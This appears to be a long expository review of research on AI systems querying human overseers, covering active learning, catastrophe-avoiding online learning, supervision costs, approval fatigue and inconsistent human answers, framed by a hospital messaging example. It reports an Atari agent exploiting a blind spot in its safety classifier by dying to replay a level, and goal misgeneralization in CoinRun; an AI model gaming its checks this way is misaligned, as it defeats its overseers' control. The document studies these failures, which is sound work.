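An agent that learns only from its own experience has to do something dangerous before anyone can tell it not to. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let people judge invented behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. The system collects examples of what happens in an environment and learns a simulator from them.
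2. A committee of networks learns from a few labelled demonstrations to classify each step of behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. The system searches for four kinds of behaviour to show the user: one on which the networks disagree most, one they rate highest, one they rate lowest, and one unlike anything labelled so far.
4. The user labels the steps, and the networks train again on the enlarged set.
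5. When the user is satisfied with the networks' judgements, an agent uses them to plan its actions.

The behaviour that the networks rate highest can expose cases they wrongly score as good, before an agent exploits the mistake. The behaviour they rate lowest adds examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary experience. Reddy and colleagues treat every search except the one for low-rated behaviour as a stand-in for the value of information, which would take far too much computation to calculate exactly.

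The example of choosing between concepts involves a train that can continue on its track or switch to another. In all the labelled situations, either one track is empty or fewer people are on the current track. Someone who wants the fewest deaths and someone who refuses to redirect harm onto others give the same verdicts in these situations. The system should therefore invent a situation where the two views conflict, with more people on the current track but still some on the other.

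Each search balances how informative the behaviour is against how realistic it is. If *J*(τ) is the score of behaviour τ on one of the four aims and *p*(τ) is its probability according to the simulator, the system looks for the τ with the largest value of

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

A small λ allows stranger behaviour. Reddy and colleagues found that the best setting depended on the task. In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It trained in a corner far from the trap and was tested in the corner next to it, so it could learn about the danger only from unrealistic questions that placed it directly in the trap. With handwritten digits, where the networks trained on 5 to 9 and had to recognize 0 to 4, a moderate λ worked best.

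In a car-racing game, realistic questions worked best. At first, even with a high λ, the search produced sequences that people could not make sense of, much like Yudkowsky's grey pictures. Reddy and colleagues fixed this by starting each sequence from a real scene and changing how the search built the steps that followed.

In the navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods asked only about behaviour that an agent had carried out in training. They learned to recognize none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The task was designed to show this difference. When the test began from the same corner as the training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. Simulated users who knew the rewards perfectly gave all the labels, so the experiments could not measure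 how often a strange question would confuse a person.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. An agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn a simulator, and 10 hours judging clips it generated. Unsafe behaviour in training was 3 to 20 times rarer with ReQueST than with standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. All the remaining falls were the contractors' own mistakes. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge, but it then collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

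The form of the answer made a large difference here. Contractors drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment of a clip. When they used the three labels from 2019 instead, the agent could barely collect one apple reliably. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so "good" labels were scarce, whereas a curve could also show the agent getting closer to one.

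Rahtz and colleagues used only the highest-rated and lowest-rated behaviour, so they didn't test questions chosen by disagreement. They also assume that a person can recognize an unsafe situation on sight. This is true of a cliff edge but doubtful in case A, where the father never finds out and the daughter stays calm. A simulated scene of her reading the message would look fine. The overseer has to be told that the father did not give permission, and the system has to identify that fact as relevant.

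### Easy questions

A person can understand both options and still be unable to choose between them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate, where every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. The question that halves this range most exactly is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but hardly anyone could tell the two apart.

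The fault lies in *volume removal*, a then-popular rule that picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the user the same option twice gets the best possible score under this rule. The robot can't predict which copy the user will pick, and the rule gives higher scores to questions whose answers are harder to predict. Expected information gain subtracts the user's own uncertainty, so the same question scores zero.

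Suppose people's choices match their real preference 55% of the time when the options are rated 4.9 and 5.1, and 95% of the time when they are rated 2 and 8. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, an answer to the hard question gives the robot 0.007 bits of information, and an answer to the easy one gives it 0.71. The robot would need to ask about a hundred hard questions to learn as much as it would from one easy question.

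Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people answer questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 answer questions about a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in mixed order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In separate tests with simulated users, an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers.

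The robot stops asking when no question would provide enough information to justify asking it. To apply this rule, it only needs to look one question ahead, because on average earlier answers can't increase the information a later question adds. Plan quality is different, since two permissions can improve a plan together when neither does alone. This is why looking one question ahead failed for the robot that needed two permissions to reach its switch.

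A question with more possible answers can provide more information, but it takes longer to answer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared three types of question for teaching a classifier whether words feel positive or negative. A person could label one word, pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, or rank all four and mark where the positive ones end. The total times below are the time per question multiplied by the number of questions.

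| Form | Seconds per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the dividing line | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 85% fewer questions than labelling but takes only about 42% less time, a slightly smaller saving than picking one of four gives. Ranking has the advantage with longer lists. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues calculate that ranking ten words yields the most information per second, and they report that choosing the question format by information per second cut the total time by more than 57%. Lists of three were best when people had to pick a single word.

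People recruited online provided the response times, but the classifier was trained on answers from simulated annotators based on recorded human ratings. Reading four hospital messages would also take much longer than reading four words, which could change the order of the table. The method assumes that every item has a place on one scale. Words run fairly naturally from negative to positive, but an overseer who cares about both consent and distress has to decide how much of one outweighs the other before she can rank two cases. The accuracy figures leave out neutral words such as "branch" and "mouth", so they don't show how well ranking would work on the borderline messages the hospital most needs to ask about.

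## The query budget when mistakes cannot be undone

A hospital can't take back a diagnosis once someone has read it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) work out how often a learner has to ask for help when a single mistake could do irreparable harm. They call any such harm a *catastrophe*, whether a serious medical error or a larger disaster, and the overseer who answers the questions a *mentor*. Unlike a KWIK learner, their learner may make mistakes, as long as the total chance of catastrophe stays small.

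### Safety over a whole run

At each step, the learner meets a case and either acts or queries the mentor, who shows it what to do. The probability that action *y* avoids catastrophe in case *x* at step *t*, given that no catastrophe has happened yet, is μₜ(*x*, *y*). The chance of avoiding catastrophe for *T* steps is the product of each step's probability.

The chance of avoiding a catastrophe altogether is the product of each message's chance of being safe, so it can be low even when the average risk is tiny. If each message has a 99.99% chance of being safe, the hospital has only a 37% chance of sending 10,000 messages without a catastrophe.

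The learner's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run minus the learner's chance. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer. The usual guarantee covers only the average regret per step. A learner could make 1,000 mistakes in a million steps and still come close to meeting that guarantee, even though any one of those mistakes might be catastrophic.

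The learner never observes the probability that an action will cause irreversible harm. A hospital finds out that a message ruined someone's life, but not how likely a harmless message was to do so. The mentor's answers are therefore the learner's only feedback, and a small regret means only that the learner is nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the system at all if no available mentor is almost always safe.

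To apply an answer to a new case, the learner needs some connection between cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one case is almost as safe in a similar one. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action in case *x*, and *x*′ is another case, then

| μₜ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μₜ(*x*, π(*x*′)) | ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

The constant *L* limits how quickly the risk can change. If *L* is 1 and two cases are 0.001 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

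The assumption holds only if the distance between cases reflects whatever matters for safety. In case A, the message to the daughter reads the same whether or not her father has given permission. An assistant that measured distance by wording would treat the two situations as identical and could copy the answer "send" from one to the other. The learner doesn't have to know *L* or the ideal way to describe a case, but it must know how far a new case is from the nearest relevant case the mentor has answered.

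### How rare questions can lead to catastrophe

Even with local generalization, a learner that doesn't keep querying on some fixed share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Plaut and colleagues prove this by constructing a problem in which an answer about one case gives no information about most of the others.

Suppose every case is a point on a line from 0 to 1, all points are equally likely, and there are two actions. The line has *f* equal sections, and a coin flip for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is also safe at the edges of the section, but its chance of causing a catastrophe rises to *L*/(2*f*) in the middle. Both actions are safe where two sections meet, so the right action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

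Suppose the learner has a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. With 10,000 sections, it never asks about at least 9,000 of them and can only guess there. It therefore takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor, who knows the right action in every section, is certain to get through.

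The number of sections must be neither too small nor too large. With fewer than 1,000, the learner could ask about every section. With a million, each section would be so narrow that a wrong action would carry hardly any risk, and the learner would survive 88% of the time by guessing. If the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, some number of sections in between always works, and the chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as the run gets longer.

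Each section is like one of the unrelated exceptions that make harm slow to learn, though real exceptions are unlikely to be arranged this badly.

### Votes and distances

A learner can do much better if it knows in advance a limited set of rules that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues call a rule that gives an action for every case a *policy*. They require the set of policies to have a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used in the bounds on label complexity, and they require the cases not to be too concentrated on a few points. (With a stricter measure of flexibility, the Littlestone dimension, an adversary may choose the cases freely.)

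Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a finite list of policies that closely approximates the whole set, and give each policy the same weight.
2. At each step, query the mentor with a fixed probability, whatever the case. After an answer, reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. On the remaining steps, draw one policy at random, with heavier policies more likely to come up, and note the action it proposes.
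4. Check the stored cases in which the mentor took that same action. If none is within a set distance of the new case, query the mentor, follow the answer and store the case.
5. If one is close enough, take the proposed action without asking.

The random queries gradually shift the weighted draw towards policies that act like the mentor, so wrong actions become rare. The distance check limits how dangerous each wrong action can be. It counts only stored cases with the same action, because a mentor who held back a similar message has given the assistant no reason to send this one.

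When cases lie on a line and the algorithm runs for a million steps, it queries at random on one step in ten and treats a case as familiar if a relevant stored case is within 0.0001. It takes a wrong action about 100 times, ignoring constants and logarithms. If *L* is 1, each wrong action adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total regret is at most about 0.01.

More generally, if *n* numbers describe each case, the two bounds grow roughly as

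queries: *T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2))

regret: *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1))

| Dimensions (*n*) | Queries in a million steps | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

In ten dimensions, the learner asks about nearly three quarters of the cases and could still be 52 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. There is too much space to cover, since placing an answered case about every 0.1 takes ten cases on a line, 100 in a square and ten billion in ten dimensions. The algorithm therefore has to use a much looser standard of familiarity, accepting stored cases up to 0.27 away, so a single wrong action can be very dangerous. Reaching a regret of 0.01 would take a run of about 10⁴² steps.

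The omitted factors also matter. Including the natural logarithm of a million, about 14, would push the bound on queries above a million even in one dimension. The learner can't ask more questions than there are steps, so the full bound is uninformative for a run of this length. The table is useful for comparing dimensions, but a hospital could not use it to plan staffing.

These bounds are for the worst case. Real messages may vary in only a few ways that matter, but a designer would have to know which ones.

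### Actions that change what comes next

An assistant could avoid every catastrophe in this model by doing nothing useful, for example by withholding every message whenever that is safe. Its actions may also affect which cases it faces later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a learner that must earn rewards in an environment where some changes are permanent.

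Plaut and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. One leads to a state with a high reward and the other to a state with a low reward, and the learner can never leave either state. Without help, it has no way to tell which action is which. Some definitions of regret would count a learner stuck in the bad state as successful, because it does as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

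The algorithm hardly changes. It takes any suitable method for predicting the mentor's actions, corrects it with random queries, and adds the distance check. The new part is a proof that avoiding catastrophe in the earlier sense also protects the rewards. Each small risk can put the learner in a worse state than the mentor would have reached, which can reduce every later reward. Over *T* steps, the lost reward is therefore at most *T* + 1 times the regret in a version of the earlier model that adds the risks instead of multiplying the chances of survival.

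Both the number of queries and the lost reward grow roughly as *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)). Over a million steps, with at most one unit of reward per step, that is about 32,000 queries and 32,000 units of lost reward in one dimension (*n* = 1), and about 530,000 of each in ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues concede that for large *n* their bounds are "only barely sublinear", meaning that the share of steps with a query falls very slowly as *T* grows.

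The guarantee also requires the mentor's policy to be in a known set, the learner to see the complete state of its environment, and the learner's distances to be exact. Plaut and colleagues compare the last condition to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which does not exist. They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest starting the learner with existing examples so that its queries don't have to cover the whole space. The hospital's labelled messages could be those examples, but only for the kinds of case they include.

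### Four hours of Pong

Suppose an overseer needs 30 seconds to read a message and answer. At that rate, 100,000 answers take about 830 hours, and 720,000 take 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured this kind of labour in an early experiment. A person watched a new agent learn to play an Atari game and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. After about four and a half hours, a classifier that had learned from the person's decisions took over the blocking for the rest of the training.

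The supervised agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, supervision reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not eliminate them. An early version of the classifier did not detect the danger in the top right corner. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait there for the coyote to kill it, which let it repeat part of the level and collect more points. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's 20,000 training labels, and the retrained version reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

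They estimated the human time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The new agent attempted catastrophes often, so the person didn't have to wait long for 120 examples. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only once in about 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

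A safer agent can therefore take more human time to supervise, because the overseer has to watch more harmless behaviour for each useful example. Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, and counted every fall from a ledge as a catastrophe. An agent of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and a person would have needed at least a year to watch those frames.

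These projections date from 2017 and assume someone watches every frame. Current models usually start with broad knowledge and can learn a simple concept from fewer examples. An assistant that asks selectively would also spare its overseers from reviewing most harmless cases. Saunders and colleagues proposed this on the strict condition that whenever a new kind of catastrophe comes up, the system either blocks the action or makes sure a person is overseeing it.

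### Asking after the coin

An agent can stay within its budget and still ask at the wrong moments. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must get past monsters to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in testing. The agent learns to run right, and in testing it may jump over the coin and keep going. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

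When the agent asked for help, an expert agent chose its next move. Trinh and colleagues had trained the expert on the test levels to stand in for a human mentor. They tried five rules for when to ask, all based on how uncertain the agent was about its move. One rule had it ask when it was less confident than it had been on 80% of its training steps. Asking for help always improved the agent's results, but it asked mostly at the far-right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin.

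Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which flags scenes unlike those in training. This worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. But an agent that asked at random did about as well as agents using the detectors, and significantly better than agents using the rules based on uncertainty, probably because its questions were spread over the whole level and some came before it reached the coin.

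To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. The system that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running to the right had been enough to earn the reward.

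This is a serious problem for any rule based on distance. If an agent's representation leaves out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle looks familiar, so the agent doesn't ask. The timing of the random queries in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm doesn't depend on the representation, so these queries could still reach such cases, but only by chance.

More varied training can prevent the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level. As with consent, though, designers have to know that the coin's position matters before they can vary it.

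Agents can learn to ask for help before they make a mistake. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to identify handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.25 for asking for help. The agent held 2,000 separately trained networks and planned for the least favourable of every 20 it sampled. It asked for help 89% of the time when shown a single picture of clothing, which it had never seen before. It asked about 68% of letters, and the ones it did not ask about looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". It asked about only 2% of ordinary digits.

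A picture of a boot differs from a picture of a digit almost everywhere, while the coin takes up only a few pixels of a scene that otherwise looks normal, which may explain much of the contrast. Case A is closer to the coin, because everything about the message is ordinary except the missing permission.

### When people stop reading

The mentor in the theory follows one fixed policy, so the 100,000th answer is as good as the first. People may not be that consistent. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found that using annotators' past accuracy, mood and fatigue to choose who labels each case reduced labelling errors. But Mortágua simulated the annotators and assumed a 2% or 4% loss of performance from fatigue.

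Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts.

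Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

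Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product, which now uses an automatic check by default on several plans. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had less to lose than in their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between the people who saw many prompts and those who saw few. For these reasons, 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how hospital staff would behave, but the results do show how easily people can approve something dangerous when they are supposed to be checking it.

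People understandably read less carefully as they get more questions. If 999 prompts in 1,000 are safe, approving all of them without reading gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. Reading takes effort, interrupts other work, and almost never changes the decision. Each unnecessary question takes a few seconds and leads the overseer to expect that the next one will be safe.

Asking staff about more messages can lead them to catch fewer harmful ones. As a rough example, suppose the assistant has 100 borderline messages a day, ten of them harmful, and asks about all of them in random order. If staff catch 17% of the harmful messages in the first half and 5% in the second, roughly as the testers did, they catch 1.1 a day on average. Now suppose the assistant asks only about the 20 messages most likely to be harmful, which include eight of the ten. If staff catch 17% of those eight, they catch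 1.36 a day on average, although they never see the other two.

A careless approval can also do lasting damage. In the algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the learner stores the answer and uses it to justify the same action in similar cases. A tired person who answers "send" once could therefore approve a whole group of messages, because the distance check would treat them as familiar.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may read more carefully when a question covers a whole piece of work, though plans may also give them more to object to. The hospital could similarly ask staff once about a type of disclosure instead of asking about every message that contains one.

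Software could also handle the obvious cases. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. The software developer Simon Willison points out that it still missed 11%, though he agrees that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe. A check like this works when people already agree on what is dangerous. It can't decide case A, but it could spare the hospital's overseers the routine questions that make them less attentive to case A.

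Agents also ask questions unprompted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The CoinRun agent also asked more when it was uncertain, but by then it had usually passed the coin.

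Experienced Claude Code users let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Interrupting instead of approving each step can be a sensible use of attention if the user can undo the damage, but not in case A.

Most coding agents would take up much less human time if they asked only about irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though a model made these judgements. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so almost everything the hospital assistant does would count.

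The hospital could at least check whether its overseers are still paying attention by occasionally adding a known harmful message to the queue. If they approve many of these messages, the assistant should ask fewer questions, or the hospital should divide the questions among more people.

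## When overseers are unsure or disagree

Even an overseer who reads every message carefully will get some wrong, and the assistant tends to send her the ones she finds hardest. A few answers settle the disputed messages that are easy for a person, and those still in dispute are likely to be hard for people to judge too.

### What an unreliable answer is worth

An answer about case A, the diagnosis disclosed to the daughter, was worth 1.4 in the earlier calculation because the overseer was always right. Suppose instead that she is right 90% of the time, whether or not the message is harmful. The chance of harm is 0.3, so the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

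| | She answers "no harm" | She answers "harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Message is harmless | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Message is harmful | 0.03 | 0.27 |

If she answers "harm", the assistant holds the message back and gets 0, as it would have without asking. If she answers "no harm", it sends the message, which brings a benefit of 2 in the first row and a loss of 20 in the second:

0.63 × 2 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.66

So an error rate of one in ten takes away more than half the value of the question. At 80% accuracy, the same sum is 0.56 × 2 − 0.06 × 20, or −0.08. Sending the message after "no harm" would then be worse than holding it back, so the assistant would hold it back whatever the answer, and the question would be worth nothing. A "no harm" answer lowers the chance of harm from 30% to 9.7%, but with these stakes the assistant should send the message only if the chance is below 9.1%.

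If *a* is the overseer's accuracy, the question starts to have value when 1.4*a* exceeds 6(1 − *a*), which happens at about 81%. The figures 1.4 and 6 are the benefit and the loss, each multiplied by its probability. For any single message, an answer can change the decision only if

*a* / (1 − *a*) > the larger of these two amounts / the smaller

| Message | Value if always right | At 95% | At 90% | At 80% | Accuracy needed |
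|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: diagnosis to the daughter | 1.4 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0 | 81% |
| Case B: prognosis on request | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 89% |
| Case C: bill for a needless test | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97% |

Asking about the bill, which vote entropy ranks first, is worthwhile only if the overseer is almost always right. These figures treat each message on its own, and an answer is worth more if it also guides later decisions. Still, an assistant that assumes every answer is correct can do worse than if it hadn't asked. With an overseer who is right 70% of the time, sending case A whenever she says "no harm" leads to an average loss of 0.82.

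### The same question on another day

It is easier to check whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated than to measure how accurate they are about harm, which would require an agreed list of right answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients who both needed a kidney and asked who should get the only one available. Each session had 60 pairs, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and the facts about them in a new order so that people would be less likely to recognize the repeats.

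In the larger of the two studies, which analysed answers from 52 people, three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were hard. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. People went against their own usual choice in at most 1% of their answers on the easy pairs and in 12% to 14% on the hard pairs. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

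Haste doesn't seem to explain this. For the hard pair just described, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, and the others took 9.1. The number of facts to compare doesn't explain it well either, because the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in as many respects as those in the hard pairs. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and found that people changed their answers more when those weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. They also had people confirm every choice in a window. People went back less than 2% of the time, even on the hard pairs, so a hospital can't expect an "Are you sure?" button to catch many of these changes.

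*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. People changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on the harder pairs. About half tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Another 153 kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact. A model trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest people.

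A hospital would want its assistant to follow a person's considered change of mind but ignore a lapse of attention, and the record of choices looks the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues argue that systems need people's reasons as well as their choices. Without reasons, designers have no good basis for choosing between the earlier answer and the later one.

Consistency also limits accuracy, assuming that one of the two patients is the right choice. Someone who picks her own favourite 86% of the time can't be right more often than that. The limit for a group can be much lower. In the hard pair described above, 53% of all answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, so at most 53% were right. For the other two hard pairs, the limits are 63% and 72%. All three are below the 81% that case A requires. The comparison is rough, because these were lay people making hypothetical choices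 about kidneys, and hospital staff may agree more about breaches of confidence.

### Choosing questions for people who change their minds

Active learning is more vulnerable to inconsistent answers than an ordinary survey, because each answer determines the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, identify three assumptions behind the method that moral judgements may violate: people's preferences stay the same throughout, the learner uses the right kind of model, and the answers aren't too noisy.

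They broke each assumption in simulations. In most simulations, a simulated person scores each case by a weighted sum of its features and prefers the case with the higher score. The learner asks for 5 to 50 comparisons, estimates the weights and predicts the person's answers to 1,000 new comparisons. One learner picks comparisons at random, another picks the comparison closest to its current dividing line, and a third picks by expected information gain. Each result is an average over 50 simulated people.

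To test stability, Keswani and colleagues changed each simulated person's weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some people switched to using a single feature, others went from one feature to all of them, and others got completely new weights. Both active learners did better than random questions before the change. With five features, the learner that used information gain regained its lead within about 10 comparisons when a person switched early to a single feature, and within 20 when a person got completely new weights. With ten features and a late change, both active learners often did no better than random questions for the rest of the run, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to refine preferences that the person no longer held.

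Choosing questions also helped little when the learner had the wrong kind of model. When the person decided by if-then rules and the learner assumed a weighted sum, the best active learner did only slightly better than random selection after 30 comparisons with many features, and no better with few. Hiding some of the person's features from the learner reduced its accuracy, and choosing questions helped less as more features were hidden. An assistant that doesn't record whether the father gave permission would be missing such a feature.

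Noise had different effects depending on where it entered. In one version, the person scores both cases correctly but makes a random error ε when comparing them:

choose A if *u*(A) − *u*(B) + ε > 0

The learner that used information gain outperformed one that asked random questions, even when these errors were large. In the other version, where the person uses slightly different weights each time, active selection brought almost no benefit. A likely reason is that a learner can limit the effect of the first kind of noise by comparing very different cases, where a small error can't reverse the answer. When the weights vary, the error grows with the difference between the cases.

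A learner can discount old answers, ignore the first few, or consider more kinds of model, but Keswani and colleagues point out that designers need to know which problem they have before they can choose a remedy. Their results come only from simulated people with fairly simple preferences, and they call for studies in which real people answer both kinds of question. A hospital could run a small version by asking some questions at random and checking whether the deliberately chosen ones teach the assistant more.

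### One unsure person or a divided group

Suppose 60% of overseers' answers about case A are "harm" at each of two hospitals. At the first, every overseer is unsure and says "harm" 60% of the time. At the second, 60% of overseers always say "harm" and the rest always say "no harm". A survey that asks each person once gives the same result at both hospitals. Asking each person twice distinguishes them, because two answers from the same person match 52% of the time at the first hospital and always match at the second.

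An overseer who is unsure may need more facts or more time. Neither will reconcile overseers who firmly disagree, so somebody has to decide whose view counts or what the hospital's policy is. The kidney answers look more like disagreement than uncertainty, because even on the pair that split 53 to 47, people stuck to their own usual choice 86% of the time.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) uses *human label variation* to mean plausible differences between people's answers, as opposed to mistakes. Standard active learning doesn't allow for such differences, because it assumes that every case has one true label and that the person who answers always gives it. The paper adds that most current work treats all the variation as error or all of it as genuine, although both are usually present.

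An assistant that discards every reading of "harm" that conflicts with an overseer's answer quickly fails when overseers disagree. If two of them give opposite answers about case A, every reading conflicts with one answer or the other, so the assistant has none left.

### What the assistant should store

The assistant could store the answers about case A in several ways:

| What it stores | Example | Drawback |
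|---|---|---|
| A label | "harm" | Hides the disagreement |
| A probability | 0.6 | Doesn't show whether it comes from 10 answers or 1,000 |
| A distribution | 0.6, give or take 0.15 | Takes many answers to one question |
| An abstention | "no settled verdict" | Doesn't say what to do with the message |

The margin of 0.15 is the standard error for six answers of "harm" out of ten. With 60 out of 100, it would shrink to 0.05. Gruber and colleagues note that people normally give a single label, so getting a distribution usually means combining many people's answers. A language model can supply one directly, but they warn about its biases and lack of accountability. Some earlier researchers instead let classifiers abstain on cases where people disagreed.

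An assistant that stores the share of people who say "harm" still needs a rule for acting on it. If it treats that share as the chance of harm, it will send the message in case A only if fewer than 9% of staff object, so one objector in ten can block it. That threshold might be sensible for a disclosure that nobody can take back, but choosing it means deciding how much weight to give a minority, and staff may not realize that the threshold follows from the figures for benefit and loss.

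The stored answers also affect what the assistant should ask next, because a rule that picks high-entropy cases will keep selecting messages that split the staff evenly. Gruber and colleagues describe an alternative by Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, which trains a model to predict how much people will disagree, then asks about the cases where that prediction differs most from the classifier's own uncertainty. The assistant would ask about a message if its classifier is uncertain but staff would probably agree, or if the classifier is confident but staff would probably disagree. It would skip a message if the classifier predicts an even split and staff are expected to split evenly too.

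### Choosing who answers

In 2008, Donmez and Carbonell introduced *proactive learning*, in which the learner chooses whom to ask as well as what to ask. The people available may make mistakes, decline to answer or charge different amounts.

Suppose the hospital's privacy officer is right about messages like case A 95% of the time and a ward nurse 85% of the time. The officer's answer is worth 1.03 and the nurse's 0.29. If we subtract a penalty of 0.5 for asking the officer and 0.1 for asking the nurse, the net values are 0.53 and 0.19, so the assistant should ask the officer. But if the officer replies to only half the requests and the penalty applies to every request, the net value of asking her drops to about 0.02, and the nurse becomes the better choice.

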